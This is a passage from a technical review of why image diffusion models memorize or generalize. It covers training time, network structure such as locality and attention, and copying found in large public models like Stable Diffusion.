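The optimizer probably explains part of the conflict. In SGD, the average step is the same for every batch size, and a larger batch only makes the step less noisy. At small learning rates, a model should therefore overfit after about the same number of steps at any batch size, as in the theory. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. When the batch is small, most of that size comes from random noise, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch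 size. A batch eight times larger therefore makes the useful part of each step about √8, or 2.8, times larger.

This would speed up overfitting by a factor of 2.8 over the range Marion and Wu tested, but they observed a factor of 8, so something else must contribute. The speed-up should also fade once the batch is large enough for the noise to be small. That may be why Bonnaire and colleagues did not see it with Adam, since they used full batches of 256 to 4,096 examples of very simple data. None of the three studies varied the batch size of a U-Net with both optimizers, so the explanation is untested. In all three, the memorization time grows in proportion to n at a fixed batch size.

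### The noise levels where overfitting appears

Overfitting develops unevenly across noise levels. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, compared two networks of the same design, one trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the other on all 50,000. Copies made up 92.2% of the images generated by the first network, while the second produced none. The researchers then generated images with one network but switched to the other for part of the noise range.

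| Noise range σ of the switch | Copies: 1,000-image network, switching to the other | Copies: 50,000-image network, switching to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

Only the middle range of noise levels determined whether the samples were copies. At high noise, the best guess depends on coarse features of the dataset, so the two networks behave alike. At low noise, the noisy versions of each training image cover only a tiny region of the space of possible images. A new image almost always falls outside these regions, where the network has not been trained to pull images towards training examples.

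Dodson and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to test images and using the network trained on 1,000 images to remove it. At very low noise, the network's output was almost never close to a training image, whereas the memorizing denoiser's output nearly always was. A network can therefore copy training images 92% of the time and still be far from the empirical score at low noise. The result also fits Favero and colleagues' lower bound on τ_mem, which grows as the noise falls, so a network should overfit the lowest noise levels last.

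Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their diffusion transformer, where the losses on training and held-out images separated only for σ between 0.2 and 2. Neighbouring black-and-white images in their task lie a distance of 2 apart, so the network overfits when the noise is comparable to the spacing of the data. Kaiser and Kollmann retrained a CIFAR-10 network with the images sorted into different numbers of classes. More classes widened the gap between training and held-out losses and moved it to higher noise, presumably because each class then contains fewer images.

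Early stopping could in principle be limited to the middle range of noise levels. Dodson and colleagues tried this by training less at those levels, and they report much less copying with little loss of image quality.

### Overfitting before the first copy

Counting copied images detects only the last stage of a longer process. Kaiser and Kollmann compared an ImageNet model's guesses at each noise level during image generation with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar held-out images of the same class. As training went on, the guesses became more similar to both sets, but more so to the training images. The images were therefore improving and becoming more dependent on the training set at the same time. Kaiser and Kollmann also describe a 2026 result by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, who found that samples can move closer to the training data while the test loss is still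 improving. Stopping at the lowest test loss, the usual rule, would not prevent this.

Networks also memorize some training examples earlier than others. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that typical examples are memorized before unusual ones, even though unusual examples are harder to predict from general patterns. They trained networks on 20,000 strings from the same kind of grammar that Favero and colleagues used, but made some rules much more common than others. The networks copied strings made of common parts earlier than strings made of rare ones, although no string appeared twice. This is likely because common parts occur in many examples, so their effects on the network add up.

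The same order appeared in photographs. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 CelebA faces and estimated how typical each face was from the dataset's 40 labels, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". The network began copying faces with common combinations of features sooner than others. A dataset's memorization time is therefore an average over examples that are memorized at quite different times, and removing duplicates does not protect the most typical ones.

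Models took longer to copy datasets with more rare features, and the delay was longest when the rare features were at the top of the hierarchy. In photographs, these would be unusual kinds of object more than unusual textures. So τ_mem depends on the variety of the data as well as on n, and predictions from small subsets may be less reliable if the subsets are less varied than the full dataset.

The networks also began copying fragments of training strings before they generated any complete copies. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured this copying by counting how often a generated fragment matched one in the training set and subtracting the matches expected by chance. For example, if the training set contains 20% of all valid fragments of some type, a model that had learned the rules perfectly would match it 20% of the time. If a model matches it 60% of the time, the estimated copying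 rate for fragments is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 50%.

At the start of memorization, the networks also generated common fragments too often and rare ones too seldom. The paper calls this output "slop". The face model went through a similar phase after its images had become good but before full copying. In the smaller face network, FID rose during this phase. This rise might be related to the double descent that Marion and Wu found, but the only evidence is that the curves have similar shapes.

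In the grammar experiments, the test loss usually started to rise before the shift towards common fragments, so stopping at the lowest test loss generally avoided the shift. But the two can happen close together, so a developer who saves the network only occasionally may pick a version from after the shift. Using a smaller network does not guarantee protection either. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared face-generating networks of 63 and 109 million parameters, the smaller one started copying later but spent longer overproducing common features.

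## Experiments on network structure: locality, weight sharing and attention

The experiments on network size and training time mostly used one type of network, the U-Net, and measured when it starts to copy training images. They explain less about why the network's new images look as they do. In Marion and Wu's explanation, the architecture determines which functions a network can compute, and the optimizer selects one of them. To isolate the architecture's role, several groups have calculated the best possible denoiser under a structural restriction, such as using only nearby pixels, and compared its images with those of trained networks.

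### The best denoiser limited to patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, study purely convolutional networks, which lack the attention layers that let every part of an image influence every other part. Kamb and Ganguli impose two restrictions. Under locality, the output at a pixel depends only on the noisy pixels in a square patch around it. Under equivariance, which follows from weight sharing, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

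They then look for the function with the lowest training loss among those that obey the restrictions. The argument is the one that gives the memorizing denoiser, applied to one pixel at a time. For a pixel q, the network receives only the noisy patch x_q and has to guess the clean value at q. The squared error is smallest when the guess is an average of that pixel over the training images:

D(x; σ) at q = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ(q), with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x_q − yᵢ,q‖²/2σ²)

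Here yᵢ,q is the patch of training image i around pixel q, and the weights add up to one. The memorizing denoiser has the same form but measures the distance between whole images, so every pixel uses the same weights. In the local version the weights differ from pixel to pixel, so they can concentrate on one training image in one corner of the picture and on a different one in the opposite corner.

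Weight sharing removes information about where a patch lies, so the sum includes patches from every position in every training image. Locality and weight sharing have quite different effects on what the best denoiser generates.

| Restriction | Generated images |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Weight sharing only | Training images, possibly shifted |
| Locality only | Mixtures of patches from different training images, each in its original position |
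| Both | Mixtures of patches from any training image and any position |

Locality can produce new images even when the training set has only two, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1). The weighted average reduces to tanh(S/σ²), where S is the sum of the noisy values that the denoiser can use. Without locality, S covers the whole image and is the same for every pixel, so the picture turns entirely black or entirely white. With locality, each pixel follows the majority in its own patch. If the image is a ring of 32 pixels and a patch is a pixel and its two neighbours, each pixel of a finished image must match at least one neighbour, which allows 4,870,846 patterns. Kamb and Ganguli use the same two training images with 3 × 3 patches. They also prove more generally that, if sampling converges, each pixel of the finished image equals the centre pixel of the training patch closest to the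 patch around it. They call such an image a "patch mosaic."

The restrictions also help the training set cover the possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but a 5 × 5 colour patch has only 75. With weight sharing, each image supplies about 1,000 training patches, so 50,000 images supply about 50 million. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives the same effect for models of images whose pixels take a fixed set of values. For black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, using 5 × 5 patches reduces the number of possible inputs from 2^784 to 2^25, or about 34 million.

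### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on two kinds of convolutional network, a U-Net and a ResNet, trained on four sets of small images. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished images by r², the share of the variation in the network's pixel values that the formula accounts for. The median r² ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across networks and datasets. The memorizing denoiser matched the networks' images far less closely.

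The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula generated the same trousers from the same noise. At low noise, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the image turn into legs independently of each other, and the formula doesn't constrain the total number of legs.

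However, the theory takes the patch size as an input and does not predict what size a network will learn. Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size in the trained networks at each noise level and found that it shrinks as the noise falls.

Weight sharing also constrained the networks less than locality did. On CelebA faces, the formula without weight sharing matched the U-Net better, with a median r² of 0.90. Convolutional networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, and a U-Net's receptive field (the region of the input that can affect one output pixel) covers the whole image, so its output at each pixel can depend on the pixel's position relative to the edge. That is useful for faces, because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph. The formula with weight sharing was a better match for the ResNet, whose receptive field was only 17 × 17 pixels in a 32 × 32 image.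 The ResNet's faces were also less structured.

The formula is less accurate for networks with attention. For a U-Net with attention layers trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² over 100 images was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the memorizing denoiser. Some of the network's images looked little like the formula's. Most often, the network generated a coherent object where the formula generated a jumble of patches with a similar layout, so the formula accounts for much of the layout but not for the coherence.

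Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, reached a formula similar to Kamb and Ganguli's at about the same time. They found that several network architectures, including ones with attention, share a local bias. They derive the shapes of their patches from a trained network's average response to each input pixel, so the patches need not be square. They also average the estimates from all overlapping patches, whereas Kamb and Ganguli use only the centre pixel of each patch.

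### Patterns that follow contours

Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the network's bias differently. Their networks have no additive constants, so the output for a noisy image x is J(x)x, where J(x) is a matrix that gives the response of every output pixel to every input pixel. This matrix is approximately symmetric, and one can therefore write the output as

D(x) = Σₖ λₖ (uₖ · x) uₖ

Each uₖ is a pattern the size of the image. The network measures how much of each pattern the noisy image contains, multiplies that amount by λₖ, and adds up the patterns in the resulting amounts. A λₖ near 1 keeps the pattern, and one near 0 removes it as noise. For the best possible denoiser, the expected squared error is σ² times the sum of the λₖ, so a good denoiser keeps as few patterns as it can without losing the image. Close to a training image at low noise, the memorizing denoiser's output is constant,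 so all its λₖ are near zero.

In trained networks, the patterns that survive look like waves that follow the contours of each image and oscillate across its smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic representations. They suit photographs, which consist largely of smooth regions with sharp edges, so the patterns might come only from the data.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this by training networks on data for which contour-following waves are a poor choice. One set consisted of pictures of a disc that differ only in the disc's position, size and brightness and the brightness of the background, so five numbers describe each picture completely. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only five patterns and has an error of 5σ². The trained networks kept additional wave-like patterns and had a larger error. Networks trained on synthetic images for which contour-following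 waves are known to be the best choice came close to the best possible error.

The disc experiment is the clearest evidence that the network itself contributes something, because nothing in the disc pictures requires the extra patterns. However, it measures denoising quality and does not test whether the same networks would copy the discs after much longer training.

The harmonic patterns are not universal either. In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) did not find them in diffusion transformers, which divide an image into tiles and connect the tiles by attention. They found instead that transformers generalize better when each tile's attention falls mainly on nearby tiles. Restricting some attention layers to local windows improved generalization, and with small training sets it also improved image quality. Because this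 experiment changed the network but not the data, it supports the view that network structure affects generalization. The role of nearby tiles is still puzzling, since an ordinary transformer has no built-in bias toward them.

### Locality as a property of the data

According to Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, the preference for nearby pixels comes from the images. They start with the best denoiser that is a linear function of its input, known as the Wiener filter. It splits an image into the principal components of the training data, which are the directions in which the images vary independently. If the variance along a component is v, the filter multiplies that part of the noisy image by

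v / (v + σ²)

The filter barely changes components that vary much more than the noise and nearly removes those that vary much less. It is local whenever neighbouring pixels in the data are strongly correlated, even though it uses no convolutions.

To see why, suppose that two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. Their principal components are the sum and the difference, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. At σ = 1, the filter's estimate of the first pixel puts a weight of 0.37 on its own noisy value and 0.28 on its neighbour's. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. A distant pixel with no correlation to either would get no weight at any noise level. The filter's effective patch therefore shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli measured in their networks.

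Lukoianov and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave this way. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer responded to nearly the same input pixels, although attention gives the transformer access to the whole image. Both patterns resembled the Wiener filter. On centred photographs of faces, the U-Net's responses were not local. The region that influenced a pixel near one eye had a complicated shape and differed from the region for a pixel in the centre of the face.

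In the most direct comparison, they added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a random colour that averaged out to zero over the dataset. This left the mean image unchanged but made the pixels inside the W vary together. A U-Net trained on these images responded to a W-shaped region at noise levels well below the strength of the added pattern. Convolutions do not force a U-Net to be local, since this one learned a non-local pattern as soon as the data contained it. The result does not extend to networks with a small receptive field, such as Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet, which could not have used the whole W.

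But the data can't be the only source of locality, because the memorizing denoiser also depends only on the data and is not local. Pixel correlations produce locality only in a denoiser that relies mainly on means and covariances. The Wiener filter does so because it is linear. A large U-Net is not linear, so something else must keep it close to those statistics. Training time could explain this, since the solvable networks learn the covariance of the data early and the individual examples late. Lukoianov and colleagues' results therefore fit dynamical regularization well, although they did not study how the responses change during training. According to the revised abstract of their paper, the architecture also plays some role in capturing the locality patterns in the data and influences image quality.

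*Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) bases a training method on their account. It uses masking to weaken pixel correlations that arise only because the training set is small, which changes the locality of the resulting denoiser.

### How much the formulas explain

Lukoianov and colleagues also built a formula that keeps the weighted average of Kamb and Ganguli but replaces the square patches with regions taken from the Wiener filter, so it needs no measurements from a trained network. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) then showed that all these formulas are special cases of one family. Its members differ in which input pixels count towards the similarity, how they combine overlapping guesses, and which images they draw on. The table gives the r² of each formula against a trained network on CIFAR-10 in two separate tests.

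| Denoiser | Test by Lukoianov and colleagues | Test by Niedoba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing denoiser | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, local with weight sharing | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Patches from network responses (2025) | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Regions from the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Formula fitted to a trained network (2026) | not tested | 0.76 |
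| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores 0.90 in their own test on CIFAR-10 but only 0.30 and 0.66 here. The tests used different networks and samplers, and Kamb and Ganguli report medians while the others report averages, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the networks. But the formula does not match every convolutional network as closely as it did in the original test.

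The Wiener filter is a linear denoiser, so it can only generate Gaussian samples, which contain no recognisable objects. Yet in the larger test it reached an r² of 0.72 and beat every other formula that had not been fitted to a network. A high r² mostly reflects getting the large areas of light, dark and colour right, and differences of a few hundredths between formulas are weak evidence about how networks work.

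Niedoba and colleagues replaced the formula's sharp-edged patches with pixel weights that vary smoothly, and fitted those weights to a trained network. This improved the match most at intermediate noise levels. They then let the formula take patches from more images. Adding shifted copies of the training images helped at low noise but sometimes made the match worse at higher noise. Only mirror images and images generated by a diffusion model helped consistently. The mixed results for shifted copies count against weight sharing as a general explanation, since a network that followed the same rule at every position should resemble a formula that uses shifted patches. Lukoianov and colleagues likewise found no benefit from adding shifts. Even the best formula matched the trained network much less closely than a second network did, and its images still had fine-grained artefacts and little global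 coherence.

### Trained networks as Gaussian denoisers

The Wiener filter does well because a trained network's score is close to the score of a Gaussian over much of the noise range. In 2023, Wang and Vastola reported this for high noise, and Li, Dai and Qu later found the same, particularly in models that generalize. Dodson and colleagues prove that denoising is nearly linear when the noise is large enough.

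For a linear denoiser, the sampler's path can be calculated exactly. Along a principal component with variance v, the deterministic sampler shrinks the image in proportion to √(v + σ²) as the noise level σ falls. If the starting noise is large, the amount of that component in the finished image is √v times its amount in the starting noise, rescaled to a standard Gaussian. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* describes this mapping and notes that features of the final image can therefore be traced to small components of the initial noise. It also explains why sampling paths in models as large as Stable Diffusion stay close to a plane, although the images have very many dimensions.

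A shared covariance can thus give networks of different architectures the same coarse layout, just as it can for networks trained on different images. But it has little bearing on copying, because Dodson and colleagues found that even the memorizing denoiser behaves like the trained networks at high noise. Copying depends on the middle of the noise range, where the linear approximation is no longer accurate enough.

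### One dataset, several networks

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, reject both the local account and the purely statistical one. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated images from the same starting noise. The variants differed in the number of channels, the treatment of the image's edges, and the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network and so widen its receptive field.

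| U-Net variant | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Three pooling layers (the usual setting) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Three pooling layers, fewer channels | Blurred images |
| Three pooling layers, edges wrapped around | Images that ignore the position of facial features |

All five networks were trained on the same data, so the data's statistics alone cannot explain the differences. Locality alone cannot explain them either, because the last two variants have the same receptive field as the usual network but generate very different images. Wrapping the edges around removes the cue that lets a convolutional network infer position. Kamb and Ganguli found a similar change in networks trained on handwritten digits, where wrapped edges produced more texture and fewer recognizable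 digits.

Only the comparison of four pooling layers with three concerns copying, and it has two weaknesses. An extra pooling layer normally adds parameters, so the network that copied was probably larger as well as less local. Levine and Weiss also trained every network for only 500 passes through the data, whereas Gu and colleagues' U-Nets, trained for far longer on 1,000 images, produced over 90% copies. The network with three pooling layers might therefore also copy if trained for longer, in which case the number of pooling layers affected τ_mem but not whether the network can copy.

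Levine and Weiss also calculate what some simple architectures generate. If the denoiser is a polynomial of degree k in its input, the generated distribution depends only on the averages of products of up to 2k pixel values. For k = 1, these averages are the mean and the covariance, so the generated distribution is again the Gaussian. In a test on the 1,000 faces, a denoiser of degree 27 generated some near-copies and some new images. *Where the Score Lives* (Finn, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the data and the network interact by deriving a score that can similarly be solved in terms of such averages.

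The outputs of a network with a narrow layer of h units must lie on a surface with at most h dimensions. In the corresponding experiment, fully connected networks with 1,000 hidden units copied the 1,000 faces, and those with 500 and 100 units did not. This bound does not establish that a capacity limit caused the difference, because even a one-dimensional curve can pass through any number of training images. The limit is stricter if the layers after the narrow one are linear, because a 500-dimensional space cannot contain 1,000 unrelated images. Faces are similar enough, though, that such a space could come close to all of them.

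### Whether structure prevents copying

A strictly local network, such as Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet, cannot compute the memorizing denoiser, so its structure explains both why it does not copy training images and what it generates instead. Such networks are rare in practice because locality that strong makes the images too incoherent.

The U-Nets and transformers in common use can draw on the entire image, and they copy training images when data are scarce and training is long. For example, Kadkhodaie and colleagues' U-Nets copied small training sets despite their bias towards contour-following patterns. As Bonnaire and colleagues argue, a bias that is present both when models copy and when they generate new images cannot by itself explain the change from one to the other.

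The formulas leave the same question open, because they describe networks at the end of an ordinary training run. Kamb and Ganguli, and Niedoba and colleagues in 2025, took the size or shape of the patches from networks that already generated new images. Lukoianov and colleagues' formula needs only the data as input, but they assumed that a network's responses follow the covariance. For a U-Net trained for a long time on 1,000 images, any of these formulas would predict mixtures of patches, even though the network produces copies. The formulas describe well what a network generates before τ_mem, but they don't predict when τ_mem comes.

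Network structure may still affect the timing of memorization, as the kernel calculations and Gu and colleagues' runs with NCSN++ suggest. It also affects the quality of the new images, as the distorted and blurred faces in Levine and Weiss's experiments show.

Locality also moves some of the copying to a smaller scale. The formula for a local denoiser gives the lowest training loss possible under its restrictions, so a local network that matched it would be as overfitted as its structure allows. Every pixel in its images would equal a pixel from a training image, and the patch around it would resemble the patch around that training pixel. The one-third distance test compares whole images, so it would normally count such an image as new.

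## Evidence from large models in public use

The controlled experiments trained each network on at most about 100,000 images. Public image generators are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web, many of which appear more than once. Under both explanations, these models should rarely copy, because their datasets are huge relative to their parameter counts and their training runs are short relative to the datasets. Researchers have searched these models for copies since 2022 and have found some.

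### Copies in public models

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, took 9,000 captions from the training data of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generated an image from each. About 170 of the images, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image. Many of these repeated only an object or a background. One phrase common in captions for wall art produced the same sofa in about a fifth of the images generated from captions containing it. The search covered 12 million of the more than 2 billion training images, so the true share is probably higher.

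Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counted only near-identical copies of whole images. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, 175 million in all. A pixel-distance test found copies of 94 different training images, and visual inspection raised the total to 109, about 0.03% of the images they tried to recover. This is much lower than 1.88% because it counts training images rather than generated ones, and because it excludes generated images that only share an object, such as a sofa, with a training image.

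People who use these models rarely type captions from the training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) therefore ran 100,000 user-written prompts through Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training set. They compared the results with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the set, and found that 1.2% of the generated images had a similarity above 0.5 to a training image. Some of these were false matches caused by plain textures, but the partial search must also have missed some copies.

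Commercial systems also copy training images. Ryan Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports copies from Midjourney, whose training set is not public.

Newer models are harder to assess because, according to *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), no collections of known copies exist for them. Researchers therefore keep using 500 prompts that made Stable Diffusion v1.4 copy training images. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), for example, uses 446 image-caption pairs from v1.4. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tried the 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.0, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, and only 39 of them gave a similarity above 0.3. This does not show that version 3.0 copies less overall, because it may have memorized images other than those the prompts target.

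### How far training stops short of copying

Published training figures allow a rough check of Marion and Wu's view that real training runs end before τ_mem. In Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Net with 4 million parameters, copying began after about 300 training steps for every image in the training set. Each step used 512 images, so this amounts to about 150,000 passes through the data.

DDPM, the 2020 model that set the standard recipe for image diffusion, was trained for 800,000 steps on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained for 740,000 steps on a filtered selection of images, after 431,000 steps on other selections, according to its model card. Nasr and colleagues put its training set at 160 million images. The table uses only the 740,000 steps, but including the earlier ones would not change the order of magnitude.

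| | DDPM on CIFAR-10 | Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 160 million |
| Steps | 800,000 | 740,000 |
| Images per step | 128 | 2,048 |
| Steps per training image | 16 | 0.005 |
| Passes through the data | 2,000 | 9.5 |
| Factor short of the onset, counting steps | 19 | 65,000 |
| Factor short of the onset, counting passes | 75 | 16,000 |

Somepalli and colleagues (2022) report that the final training stage used 600 million images. With that number, the gaps for Stable Diffusion would be almost four times wider.

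These factors are probably too large. Bonnaire and colleagues trained with SGD and found on synthetic data that Adam, the usual choice, reaches both τ_gen and τ_mem in far fewer steps. Larger networks also start copying training data sooner. The face images in the experiments had 1,024 gray values each, while Stable Diffusion works on colour photographs compressed to 16,384 values.

The table gives both steps and passes because experimental results conflict on which one determines the onset. The choice makes a big difference for large datasets. Urfin and colleagues estimate that a standard model for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, is trained for about 2,000 passes, roughly as many as DDPM. If passes determine the onset, the two models are equally close to copying. If steps determine it, the ImageNet model is about 30 times further from copying than DDPM, because it takes only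 half a step per image, assuming each step uses 4,096 images.

A run closer to DDPM's own conditions suggests a much smaller margin for DDPM. Favero and colleagues trained a far larger network on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 16 steps per image, or 2,000 passes, the same as in the DDPM column, and by the end 1% of its samples were copies. DDPM's smaller network should start copying later, but perhaps not much later. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from the released DDPM model and found copies of 232 training images, as one would expect if copying had barely begun.

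The margin for Stable Diffusion may also be smaller than it looks. Somepalli and colleagues (2023) continued training Stable Diffusion v2.1 on 10,000 captioned images with no added duplicates. After 100,000 steps of 16 images, or 160 passes, the most similar 5% of its outputs had a similarity of at least 0.64 to a training image. The original model's outputs were much less similar to the same images, so the extra training caused the copying. By this measure, Stable Diffusion v1.4 stopped after about 1/17 of the passes and 1/2,000 of the steps needed for copying to begin. However, continued training on a small set differs from training on 160 million images, and copying may have begun well before 160 passes.

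All of these estimates put Stable Diffusion before the point in training where it would start copying a typical image, which agrees with the dynamical account. But a network too small to store its dataset would also produce few copies at this point.

### Why duplicated images come first

The clearest pattern in the images copied by Stable Diffusion is that they tend to be duplicated in its training data. Most of the training images that Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates, although their search favoured such images. In the 2022 study by Somepalli and colleagues, training images that closely matched a generated one appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random training image.

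The dynamical account explains why models memorize duplicated images. An image that appears k times has a weight of k/n in the loss instead of 1/n, so the network fits it about k times sooner. The network learns an image with 100 copies among 160 million about as early as a unique image in a set of 1.6 million. Only uneven duplication has this effect. Somepalli and colleagues point out that repeating every image 1,000 times would not change the trained model if the number of steps stayed the same.

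López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, tested the effect of duplication by adding repeated images to CIFAR-10. They repeated 64 images between 2 and 800 times, with eight images at each of eight repeat counts. These repeats made up about a fifth of the enlarged training set. After 500,000 training steps, a third of the network's samples were copies of the 64 images.

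They also measured how stably the network reproduces an image by applying the denoiser repeatedly to its own output at a fixed noise level. The critical scale is the highest noise level at which this process still returns the original image. The median critical scale was 0.14 for training images that appeared once, about the same as for images outside the training set, and above 1 for images with eight or more copies. In a model trained on the same photographs without the repeats, the 64 images had critical scales of at most 0.27, so the repeats caused the difference.

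This experiment gives another estimate of when memorization begins. The training set had about 62,600 entries, so the network took eight steps per entry. Images with one copy were not yet memorized after eight steps, while images with eight copies were memorized after the equivalent of 64. If duplication speeds up learning in proportion to the number of copies, memorization begins somewhere between 8 and 64 steps per image, far below the 300 in Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Net. The comparison is rough because the critical scale detects a memorized image before it appears in the network's samples.

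The numbers fit Stable Diffusion less well. If its training fell short of the onset of memorization by a factor of 65,000 in steps or 16,000 in passes, an image would need that many copies to be memorized, but copying was already common among images with a few hundred copies. The factor of 17 from the continued training of v2.1 is much closer. The laboratory value of τ_mem therefore seems to overestimate the time needed to memorize a captioned image by a factor of 100 or more.

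Captions probably account for much of this. A caption that belongs to a single image identifies that image to the network, much as unique labels made Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network copy. When Somepalli and colleagues (2023) repeated images together with their captions, copying increased with the number of repeats. When they gave each repeated image up to 20 different captions, copying decreased as the repeats increased. A rule that counts only how often an image appears would predict more copying in both cases. It would have to count pairs of image and caption instead, and no theory discussed so far includes captions.

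The capacity account predicts the same preference for duplicates. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 890 million parameters, fewer than six per training image, so it cannot store every image in detail. Storing some of them can still lower its training loss, as in the partial copying that *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* describes. Storing an image that appears 100 times takes about as much capacity as storing a unique image but lowers the loss 100 times as much, so a network with limited capacity would store the duplicates first. With longer training, the model would copy images with fewer and fewer duplicates under the dynamical account, whereas the set of copied images would stop growing under the capacity account.

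Duplicates do not explain all the copying, however. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again, the number of training images they could recover fell only from 1,280 to 986. Stable Diffusion v2.1 also copied some images after its developers had removed duplicates from the training data, though they may have missed some duplicates.

Differences between datasets also affect copying in ways that neither account, in its simplest form, explains. Somepalli and colleagues found no significant copying in 100,000 images generated by a model trained on ImageNet. This model has about as many parameters as Stable Diffusion and a similar training procedure, but its training set is less than a thousandth the size of the 2 billion images on which Stable Diffusion began. It has more parameters per image and, if it trained for a comparable number of steps, more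 training per image, so under both accounts it should copy more than Stable Diffusion. Somepalli and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion copies more because it uses captions, because some of its training images appear far more often than others, and because it trained long enough to overfit those images.

### What public models cannot settle

Nobody can vary a public model's training time and its architecture separately. Nasr and colleagues estimate that training a single large model costs millions of dollars, and models from different developers differ in many ways at once. This makes it hard to attribute a difference in memorization to either factor. For example, Nasr and colleagues recovered 3 of the 500 training images least like the others from Imagen, an unreleased Google model with 2 billion parameters, and none of the 3 had a duplicate. They recovered none of the 10,000 most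 unusual images from Stable Diffusion.

Imagen is more than twice the size of Stable Diffusion and, according to Nasr and colleagues, trained for more steps on a smaller dataset. The difference in memorization between the two models could be due to Imagen's size (the capacity account) or to its longer training on less data (the dynamical account). The larger network might also have reached τ_mem sooner.

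Developers of public products remove duplicates from the training data and block some prompts after training. Midjourney, for instance, stopped users from generating photographs using Steve McCurry's name because of copyright concerns. If a search finds no copies in such a product's output, the reason may be its filters rather than the network.

A network can also store training images without reproducing them in its samples. López Amado and colleagues added a few images to a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and generated 100,000 samples. The added images began to appear among the samples only when the training set contained about eight copies of them. Of the images that never appeared, the critical scale still marked 22% to 88% as memorized, depending on their source, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The share was highest for coloured handwritten digits, which look unlike the rest of the set.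 The network had stored these images but had little chance of producing them from random noise.

Nasr and colleagues saw a related effect in networks trained on half of CIFAR-10. They tested how well an outsider could use a network's errors to tell whether an image had been in its training set. Early in training, when the generated images were poor, the test identified 7% of the training images at a false alarm rate of 1%. As quality improved, this share rose to nearly 100%. Although the networks depended on almost every training image, Nasr and colleagues found copies of only 1,280 training images in about a million samples from 16 of the networks.

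## What an experiment would need to show to separate the explanations

All the explanations are compatible with a model that makes good new images at the end of an ordinary training run. To separate them, an experiment has to change something that matters under one explanation but not under another. The table lists four such changes, and its last row gives, for each explanation, a result that would count against it.

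| Test | Capacity limit | Dynamical regularization | Structural bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train far longer | Never any copies above n*(p) | Copies at any n, after a time proportional to n | No copies if the structure rules out the memorizing denoiser |
| Find the largest dataset that the model copies | Grows with p, stops growing with τ | Grows in proportion to τ | Differs between structures of equal p |
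| Speed up the slow directions of training | Same threshold | Copies appear sooner | No change |
| Change the structure at equal training loss | No change | No change | Changes whether, or what, the model copies |
| Result against the explanation | Copies from a dataset above the claimed n*(p) | No copies long after the predicted τ_mem, from a network able to store the dataset | Same copying and same new images from different structures |

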